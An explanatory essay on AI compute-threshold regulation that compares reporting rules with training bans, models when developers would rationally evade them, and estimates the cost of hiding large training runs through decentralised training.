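# When evading AI compute rules is rational: reporting regimes versus prohibitions

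## What do reporting rules and bans on large training runs require?

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer starts with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes a very large amount of text, images or other data through it in batches. After each batch, the computer changes the weights slightly so that the program predicts the data better. The finished weights are the model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and governments have been writing rules for them since 2023. Some rules require developers to disclose what they are doing. Others, so far mostly proposals, would require them to ask permission, keep their runs below a certain size or give up large runs altogether. A developer could break any of these rules in secret, though doing so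 would have drawbacks, and whether it would be sensible depends mostly on how much the developer would lose by complying.

### Why the rules count operations

Most of these rules apply above a compute threshold, which is a total number of arithmetic operations. Engineers measure this total in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP a week. At that ideal rate, 10,000 A100s would take about a year to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the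 threshold in the American laws, and a little over five weeks to complete one of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

Training compute is a useful measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before a large run begins, when they reserve the chips and money. Tests of a model's abilities can only happen once the model exists. Training compute also tracks capability. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can also check the figure without learning the developer's methods.

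Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, though, and the link has become looser. Epoch AI, a research group, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. OpenAI probably made o1-high by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main training run. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Some of that gain came from o1-high using more compute to answer each question, which doesn't count as training compute. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, and the usual way of counting a small model's training compute leaves out the large model's compute.

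*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, concluded that a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. That is good enough for a reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. Mistakes matter more under a cap, which would stop that developer from training the model.

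The threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP reaches 10^26 in under two years. Lawmakers also disagree about what counts toward the total. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act counts the main run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, while California and New York count the main run and later modifications. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only the main run, because developers adjust a model too often to re-measure it each time.

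### From disclosure to moratorium

Rules on large training runs differ in how much of a run's value a developer loses by complying. The mildest rules let the developer carry out the run and sell the model as planned, while the harshest prohibit the run altogether.

| Kind of rule | What an obedient developer loses | Real or proposed example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some staff time and some secrecy | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) |
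| Disclosure with safety duties | The same, plus the cost of tests, safeguards and security | EU AI Act (in force) |
| Approval | Time, and the certainty that the run may happen | Licensing framework of US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (proposed 2023) |
| Compulsory wait | A fixed stretch of lead time | US merger law, under which parties to a large deal file a notice and then usually wait 30 days |
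| Cap | Every run above a set size | Draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (proposed) |
| Moratorium | All large runs while it lasts | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill in the US Congress, 2026) |

The table's order is rough because each kind of rule can be weak or strong. A licence amounts to a disclosure rule with a delay if the authority always grants it, and to a ban if the authority never does. A cap far above anything developers plan to train does not restrict them, while even a brief moratorium could greatly harm a company whose foreign rivals keep training. There is still a real break in the table above the cap, because caps and moratoriums are prohibitions, and a developer cannot make a forbidden run lawful by being open about it or careful with it.

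### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act requires the provider (whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of it becoming known that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They tell providers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, so a notice can be due before training has begun.

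The notice need only give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider does not have to wait for an answer before it trains. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must carry out its duties while the Commission considers the argument.

The Act is more than a reporting rule because crossing 10^25 FLOP also obliges the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the main training run, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing risk until the model goes out of use. So a provider that hides a run will usually break several obligations at once. If the Commission finds an unreported model, it can designate the model as one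 with systemic risk and fine the provider for failing to notify it. The safety duties apply from the day the model met the condition, even if the Commission discovers it later.

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before the obligations applied have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and request corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum fine applies to giving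 misleading answers or refusing to open the model for testing.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary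 of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish.

SB 53 does not require developers to announce training runs, so a company that already has a framework in place can begin another run of 10^26 FLOP without telling the state. It must publish a report only when it releases the model. The law applies to a secret model indirectly, by requiring the developer to provide summaries on internal use and follow its own framework, and by banning false statements about risk. It also protects employees who work on safety and report violations, which makes a model harder to keep secret. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Developers below the revenue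 threshold have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern and has the same compute and revenue thresholds. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

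New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. Although filing is a condition of operating, as with a licence, the section gives the state office no power to judge a run before it starts. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

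Illinois has also passed a transparency law, which takes effect in 2027 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). American penalties are much smaller than European ones. A company with $50 billion in revenue faces a maximum penalty of $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Models, chips and the reach of a rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in American policy. It required companies to tell the federal government about any training run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

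As Heim and Koessler point out, the order also required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report the clusters themselves, whatever they used them for. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days.

Compliance with a duty to register chips doesn't guarantee compliance with a duty to report models, or vice versa. A developer might register its cluster honestly but not report one of the runs on it, or report a model truthfully after training it on unregistered chips. The two duties also help an inspector in different ways. Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the size of a declared run from checking that there are no undeclared runs. A notice from the developer helps only with the first. For the second, an inspector needs another source, such as a whistleblower or monitoring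 of large clusters. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties concerning models and the companies that develop them, but none of the three sets up a register of chips.

Evasion means breaking a rule in secret. Avoidance, a term from tax law, means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that the rule does not apply. A company that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the threshold in the EU's AI Act is avoiding the Act. If it instead trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, sells it in Europe and files nothing, it is evading the Act.

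Developers can also lawfully avoid reporting rules by keeping a model out of a jurisdiction. The AI Act binds providers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the Union's market, and the RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds a model into its own AI system can sometimes treat the model as not placed on the market if it is used only for internal processes, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

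Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less compute ends up with a weaker model. This is true for a fixed training method, but the o1 comparison suggests that a developer who changes methods can sometimes stay under a threshold and lose less capability than the reduction in compute would imply. Where this is possible, the developer can avoid the rule's requirements without penalty, instead of meeting them or secretly violating them.

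## When does breaking a rule in secret pay?

A developer that cannot lawfully get around a rule has to obey it or break it. Economists usually study that choice with the model of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. Offenders in this model have ordinary motives, and they break the law because they stand to gain or lose different amounts than other people do. They don't need to know the exact odds or calculate quickly.

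Suppose an offence brings in an income Y, and the punishment is as bad as losing an amount of money f. If p is the probability of conviction and U is the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) the offender gets from an amount of money, the expected utility of the offence is

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average amount of money, an offence pays if Y − pf is more than they could have earned lawfully, where Y is the gain from the offence, p is the chance of being fined and f is the fine. With a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, someone who could earn nothing lawfully in that time would break the rule for any gain above $2 million. Someone who could earn $5 million lawfully would need a gain above $7 million.

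Keeping a training run secret also costs money. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues that getting round a prohibition is never free, and that this is most obvious for organisations. Economists of crime call this spending "avoidance", even when the concealment is illegal.

### The two conditions

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with X FLOP. If it works openly, the run costs cX, where c is the cost per FLOP, and the model is worth V(X) to the developer, including sales, internal use and any lead over rivals. If it works in secret, the same model is worth W(X), which is usually less because the developer can't advertise it or sell it freely. The run also costs k times as much, or kcX. The authority discovers the run with probability p, and the developer then loses L, which covers fines, sanctions and perhaps the model itself.

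Under a reporting rule, an obedient developer carries out the run and bears a compliance cost r, which includes the value of any secrets it has to disclose. Its two options are worth:

- Obey: V(X) − cX − r
- Evade: W(X) − kcX − pL

Evasion is better if the second amount is larger than the first. Moving r to one side and everything else to the other gives the condition for evading a reporting rule:

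**r > [V(X) − W(X)] + (k − 1)cX + pL**

Breaking a rule in secret pays only if complying would cost the developer more than the value lost to secrecy, the extra cost of working in secret, and the expected penalty combined. Even then, the developer might do better with a smaller run that the rule does not cover.

Under a prohibition, the obedient developer can't have the run at all. It falls back on its best legal run, of B FLOP, which might lie just under a cap. Under a moratorium B could be very small, or zero. The options are now:

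- Obey: V(B) − cB
- Evade: W(X) − kcX − pL

The condition for evading a prohibition is therefore:

**W(X) − V(B) > kcX − cB + pL**

Under the reporting rule, the developer gets its model whether or not it obeys, so the model's value affects its choice only to the extent that secrecy reduces that value. If secrecy does no damage, V(X) and W(X) are equal and cancel. Under a prohibition they don't cancel, because the developer has to give up the model to obey. A more valuable run therefore gives the developer more reason to evade a ban, but no more reason to evade disclosure.

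If secrecy does reduce a model's value, the gap between the two rules widens. If secrecy takes away 40% of the value, each extra billion dollars the model would be worth in open use adds $600 million to its value in secret. Under a ban, the gain from evasion also rises by $600 million, provided the best legal run is worth no more than before. Under a reporting rule, the same extra billion raises the advantage of filing the report over staying secret by $400 million.

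This result depends on what else changes with the model's value. If a more valuable model depends on more valuable secrets, r rises too. Better training methods may make both the legal run and the forbidden one more valuable, and the temptation to evade a ban then grows only if W(X) rises by more than V(B). If the authority would confiscate a secret model on discovering it, L includes W(X). With a 40% chance of discovery, an extra dollar of secret value would then add only 60 cents to the expected gain from breaking a ban.

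People arguing about AI pauses had already drawn this contrast informally. *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a forum post opposing a six-month pause, pointed out that a group could join the pause, openly refuse, or pretend to join and carry on. It predicted a covert arms race that the most secretive groups would probably win, and called instead for making all code and training data public and treating concealment as a crime. A commenter objected that this was also a regulation and would tempt people to cheat too. Another replied that someone working in secret under a ban is faster than people who can't work at all, whereas under compulsory openness that person works alone while everyone else collaborates. Another forum essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that a pause would produce illegal labs with less concern for safety and lead legal ones to look for loopholes.

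The commenter's reply adds other developers, which the two conditions leave out. W(X) may be higher under a ban, because obedient rivals have stopped and the secret model has less competition. This could matter even more between states. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that secretly resumes work halfway through a 24-month pause catches up with the leader in under nine months. But a reporting rule handicaps the cheat less than the forum argument implies. A developer that tells a regulator how much compute it used has not published its code, so a secret rival isn't missing out on much collaboration. As another commenter observed, the secret developer can also combine its own discoveries with everyone else's public research.

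### An invented example

Suppose an open run costs $1 billion and produces a model worth $8 billion. Hiding the run doubles its cost, so k is 2, but does not lower the model's value. The authority has a 40% chance of finding the hidden run. If it does, the developer loses $5 billion, so the expected penalty is $2 billion. Obeying a reporting rule costs $100 million. Under a ban, the best legal run costs $200 million and produces a model worth $2 billion.

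Evading the reporting rule would cost an extra $1 billion in concealment and $2 billion in expected penalties, so it would pay only if compliance cost more than $3 billion, 30 times what it actually costs. Under the ban, a developer that complies makes $1.8 billion from its small legal run. A developer that evades the ban makes $8 billion, minus $2 billion for the run and $2 billion in expected penalties. That leaves $4 billion, which is $2.2 billion more than it would make by complying.

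The table changes the model's value and the damage that secrecy does to it, and leaves everything else as it was.

| Value of the open model | Share of value lost through secrecy | Compliance cost needed to make evading the reporting rule pay | Gain from evading the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | None | $3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $16 billion | None | $3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| $8 billion | 40% | $6.2 billion | −$1 billion |
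| $16 billion | 40% | $9.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

Having to keep a model secret can be enough to deter people from breaking a ban. In the third row, the hidden model is worth too little to justify breaking the ban, but if its value doubled, the need for secrecy would no longer be enough to deter them.

Hiding the run from a reporting rule would be a mistake here even if the authority had no chance of finding it, because the developer would spend $1 billion to save $100 million. The rule still needs a penalty, because a developer can also break it without hiding anything, by not filing. It then avoids the cost of concealment (k is 1) and compares r with the expected penalty alone. If the authority catches 80% of such developers, the penalty has to exceed $125 million for filing to be cheaper.

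### What heavier penalties do

If offenders are risk-neutral, they respond only to the product of p and L. Becker showed that a government could then save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily, since inspectors cost money and a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. For a ban on training runs, that would mean few inspectors and enormous fines.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modeled offenders who can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught, and found that the highest possible fine is not always the best one. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, explain that a higher fine gives offenders more reason to hide, and hiding uses up real resources, so the fine is no longer a costless transfer.

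The invented example can show how much this matters. Suppose the authority finds 80% of runs that nobody tries to hide, and that the chance falls in proportion as the developer spends more, so that p = 0.8/k. Evading then costs the developer kcX + 0.8L/k in total. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the cheapest level of concealment:

k = √(0.8L / cX)

With a $1 billion run and a $5 billion penalty, k is 2 and p is 40%, as before. If the government raises the penalty to $20 billion, the developer raises k to 4 and its chance of being discovered falls to 20%. The total cost of evading rises from $4 billion to $8 billion, rather than the $10 billion it would have reached if the developer had not reacted. Deterring the developer in the first row of the table takes a penalty of about $12 billion, compared with $10.5 billion if concealment had stayed the same. A heavier penalty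 still deters evasion, but the authority becomes less likely to find any developer it fails to deter. This formula is only an illustration, and real spending on concealment may lower p more quickly or more slowly.

Later work disagrees about how widely the argument applies. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, found that when offenders can hide, more punishment or more enforcement does not necessarily deter them. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found conditions in which the maximum fine is still best. If a government raises the fine and cuts inspections together, each dollar spent on hiding may achieve less, because there is less inspection to hide from, and offenders can end up hiding less overall. In Dechenaux and Samuel's model, the maximum fine is best when inspections are a surprise but may be too high when they are announced.

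A penalty also affects how serious an offence people commit once they have decided to break the law. Stigler's 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and might as well take $5,000. The penalty provides no marginal deterrence, which is the extra deterrence against a worse offence. A developer that has decided to exceed a cap is in the same position if the expected penalty doesn't depend on the size of the run. It will keep adding FLOP as long as they add more value than they cost.

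In the invented example, doubling the secret run would cost another $2 billion. If the larger model were worth $3 billion more, the developer would double the run unless doing so raised the expected penalty by at least $1 billion. With a 40% chance of discovery, the penalty for the larger run would have to be at least $2.5 billion higher to deter the developer. The authority could also look harder for large runs, and Stigler expects states to pursue bigger offences more tenaciously. The maximum fines in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do not rise with the number of FLOP, although an authority can fine a small breach less than the maximum.

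Under graduated penalties, the penalty for the lesser offence may have to be so low that it no longer deters that offence, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. A modest fine for slightly exceeding a cap would give evaders a reason to stay near it, but it would also produce more evaders. According to Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), tougher punishment makes offenders spend more on hiding, which lowers their chance of being caught and may lead them to commit a worse crime.

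Stigler also mentions making the offence itself more expensive, as governments do with counterfeiting when they make banknotes more complicated. For a secret training run, this would mean raising k, which would help in both conditions because concealment is part of the cost of evading either kind of rule.

### Where the calculation may fail

The two conditions treat a developer as a single, risk-neutral decision-maker that knows all the relevant amounts. Some work on AI regulation makes a similar assumption. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) design licences so that a company whose model fails a requirement can't expect to earn back its entry fee. They acknowledge that these licences don't physically stop the company and work only if the company is rational.

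Few companies are indifferent to risk. A 40% chance of losing $5 billion and a 4% chance of losing $50 billion both have an expected cost of $2 billion, but a risk-averse company fears the second more, while one that likes risk fears the first more. Becker observes that people with judicial experience generally think certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which would imply that offenders like risk. Two studies of seven American felonies supported the same view, but crimes such as robbery and burglary are weak evidence about an AI company with shareholders and lawyers. Still, a company that expects to fail unless it catches up with its rivals might accept odds that a secure company would refuse.

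Limited liability is a more serious problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the example, a developer with only $2 billion in assets faces an expected penalty of $800 million instead of $2 billion. If it hides as thoroughly as before, its gain from evading the ban rises from $2.2 billion to $3.4 billion. The compliance cost needed to justify evading the reporting rule falls from $3 billion to $1.8 billion, which is still far above $100 million. Polinsky and Shavell also describe how offenders escape fines by moving assets offshore or into related legal entities. Prison doesn't have this weakness, and Becker notes that it generally costs people more if they could earn more outside.

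The people who decide on a run also have their own interests. Suppose a manager would receive $20 million if a secret run succeeded and would lose a job worth $5 million if the authority found it. With a 40% chance of discovery, the manager expects to gain $10 million, even if the penalty would ruin the shareholders. The threat of prison could make the same manager refuse a run that would have profited the company. Polinsky and Shavell argue that if an employee can't pay a fine, the employer should, since otherwise the two together escape part of the penalty. But employers can only cut pay or dismiss people, which may not be enough to prevent offences such as bid-rigging, so prison for individuals can also be useful. Polinsky and Shavell also cite research showing that a company may choose not to monitor its staff if it would be liable for whatever it found.

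Many people obey laws they would profit from breaking. Becker's model includes willingness to offend among its variables, and Polinsky and Shavell trace the reluctance to guilt and other people's disapproval. In both conditions, this reluctance makes evading less attractive. In the example, compliance with a reporting rule hardly depends on it, but under the ban it would have to be worth at least $2.2 billion to the developer to change the decision to evade.

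Norms may have a larger effect through the staff. A reply to *Against an AI Research Moratorium* points out that a secret project needs skilled people who will not talk, and that its managers can't safely ask them beforehand, because anyone who refuses will already know about the project. Stigler gives the probability that an offender is convicted at least once as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of crimes and p is the chance of being caught for each. By the same formula, if 100 people know about a run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The developer would therefore be likely to get caught even if most of the staff were willing to break the law.

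Courts and inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly clear a share εA of the evaders they investigate and wrongly penalise a share εC of the obedient developers they investigate. Polinsky and Shavell show that the penalty's deterrent effect then shrinks to (1 − εA − εC)pL. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because they make obedience less safe. With εA at 20% and εC at 10%, the $2 billion expected penalty in the example would deter as much as an error-free one of $1.4 billion.

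Finally, developers act on their perceived chance of discovery, which may be far from the true one. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons: authorities may keep the odds secret, people are poor at judging probabilities, and a rise in enforcement from 10% to 15% may go unnoticed for a year. Under a new law on training runs, developers would also have no past cases to learn from. Misjudging the odds matters more when the decision is close. With the concealment in the example, evading the ban pays at any probability of discovery below 84%, so a developer that guesses 20% and one that guesses 70% would both do it. Hiding a run from the reporting rule loses money at every probability.

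## How much does it cost to train a large model in secret?

In the invented example, hiding a training run doubled its cost. In reality, the stealth multiplier, k, depends heavily on the size of the run. Simulations from 2026 imply that k is below 2 for a run of 10^24 FLOP and close to 40 for one of 10^26. Most of the extra cost comes from giving up the large data centre, where training is cheapest and easiest to notice.

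### Why developers train at one large site

The chips in a training run must all apply the same changes to a shared set of weights, and according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they exchange updates several times a second. Data centres therefore connect their chips with links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if the chips exchanged every update over ordinary home connections.

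Chips also break down often. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3 405B training run used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. One team can deal with all of them at a single site, but a developer with many sites needs technicians at each one or has to wait while they travel.

Large training sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* compares the biggest AI data centres under construction with aluminium smelters that draw more than a gigawatt, which are among the most power-hungry facilities in the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers data centres of this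 size impossible to hide because satellite images and power grid data reveal them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) argues that centralised training is an attractive target for regulation because it is easy to detect and only a few organisations do it.

A developer can split a run between a few large sites with very little loss in performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally. But a few large data centres are about as conspicuous as one, so a developer that wants to hide a large run needs a great many small sites.

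### What a developer loses by spreading a run out

Google's method is a form of low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips train one model but rarely exchange updates. In DiLoCo, the original version from 2023, each group starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. After many batches, each group calculates how much its weights have changed. The groups average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and resume training from the result.

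The copies diverge between exchanges because they learn from different data, and an average of several good models may be worse than any of them. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two copies go down neighbouring valleys, their average may be on the hill between them.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared communication-efficient training with conventional training. They trained models with between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies of each, and gave every model of a given size the same total amount of data. With eight copies, prediction error on new text was 3.9% higher than with conventional training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. More copies increased the error, but the increase shrank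 as the models grew.

With two copies, the largest of these models was slightly better than its conventionally trained counterpart, and so was a later model with 10 billion parameters. The improvement apparently comes from DiLoCo's occasional large updates rather than from splitting the run, since DiLoCo also beat conventional training with only one copy. An open developer could use DiLoCo at a single site too, so it is fairer to compare eight copies with one. At 2.4 billion parameters, the error was about 1.5% higher with eight.

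Closing even a 1.5% gap takes substantially more compute, because prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their single-copy results, it would take a model about 16% larger. Since they also increase the training data in proportion to the size of the model, that means about 35% more compute. Epoch AI uses the same experiments to estimate that going from one copy to eight takes somewhat more, about 1.5 times the compute. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. It goes far beyond eight copies and ignores the finding that the penalty is smaller for larger models.

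Small sites also limit the size of the model, because each group of chips normally has to hold a complete copy in its memory. This matters more as runs grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A common rule of thumb, which Charles and colleagues follow, is that a developer gets the best model for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives the most efficient size:

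N = √(compute / 120)

A run of 10^24 FLOP should then produce a model with about 91 billion parameters, and a run of 10^26 FLOP one with about 910 billion, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Suppose no site could hold more than 100 billion parameters. The smaller run would hardly be affected. To use all its compute, the larger run would have to train a model on 167 trillion tokens, far more than a model that size can make good use of, which engineers call overtraining. The model would still improve, but each extra FLOP would improve it less than it would a larger model.

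A developer can avoid the memory limit by splitting a model's layers between sites. The sites must exchange intermediate results throughout the run and compress them heavily, which can reduce accuracy. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters this way in 2026, mostly on volunteers' consumer hardware. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a conventional data centre would have, so it would need about 1.6 times the computing power to process the same amount of text in the same time.

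### The largest runs so far

By May 2026, the largest published run of this kind was Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which at least 70 participants trained over the internet, with about 17 contributing at any one time. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing and the rest exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model about a seventh of the size, had 82% computing time.

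Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, Covenant-72B scored about four points lower. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models differed in data and training recipe as well as chip location. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at choosing data. Covenant-72B's scores show that a spread-out run of this size can work, but not how much spreading it out hurt performance. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the model as one people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

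Covenant-72B was also a public project that anyone with enough hardware could join, so it is evidence of what it costs to distribute a run rather than to hide one. It used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. The run that Avraham and colleagues completed later in 2026 used about a nineteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a much larger model.

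Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the largest conventional runs have grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expects the technology to work at much larger scales but doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A wealthy company could buy the chips itself, so it would be limited mostly by money.

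### From lost efficiency to dollars

Rahman used a simulator built on published experiments, including those of Charles and colleagues and Lidin and colleagues, to estimate the cost of secretly training a large model. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register all but small clusters of chips. The simulated developer keeps every site below that registration limit. It can spend up to two years on the run, which makes sense only if a ban has slowed everyone else down.

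On these assumptions, the hardware for a secret run costs $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26. These FLOP figures are the operations a single site would need to get the same benefit, leaving aside the limit on model size. The scattered chips perform more operations than this because some of their work is wasted. A law that counts every operation would therefore cover secret runs that cost somewhat less than these.

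To find k, we also need the cost of an open run. Rahman doesn't give this cost in dollars, but estimates that a spread-out run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as the same run at one site. That implies about $10 million for the open run. If open costs rise in proportion to compute, the open run costs about $1 million at 10^24 and $100 million at 10^26. The open costs and values of k in the table come from this rough arithmetic, and the other figures are Rahman's.

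| Size of run (FLOP) | Hardware for a secret run | Hardware for an open run | k | Size after adjusting for model quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | $1 million | 1.6 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | $10 million | 3 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | $441 million | $38 million | 12 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

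The adjusted size in the top row is above 10^24 because the cheapest setup in the simulation overshot its target. After correction for the overshoot, k at this scale is closer to 1.2 than 1.6, and secrecy adds very little to the hardware cost.

For larger runs, k rises steeply. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP multiplies the cost of a secret run by 19, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies it by more than 120. The stealth premium, the extra cost of secrecy, grows from about $600,000 at 10^24 FLOP to $21 million at 10^25 and $3.7 billion at 10^26. Most of the rise in k comes between 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. At 6.6 × 10^25, the estimated size of GPT-5's training run, k is already about 35. By these figures, a k of 2 fits a run costing a few million dollars, not the $1 billion run in the invented example.

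The secret developer also gets a worse model for its money. The last column of the table gives the adjusted compute, which is the amount that would produce an equally good model at a single site with no limit on the model's size. Overtraining wastes about a third of the run's compute at 10^25 FLOP and almost four fifths at 10^26. A developer that increased its spending nearly ninefold, from $441 million to $3.8 billion, would gain only about 75% in adjusted compute.

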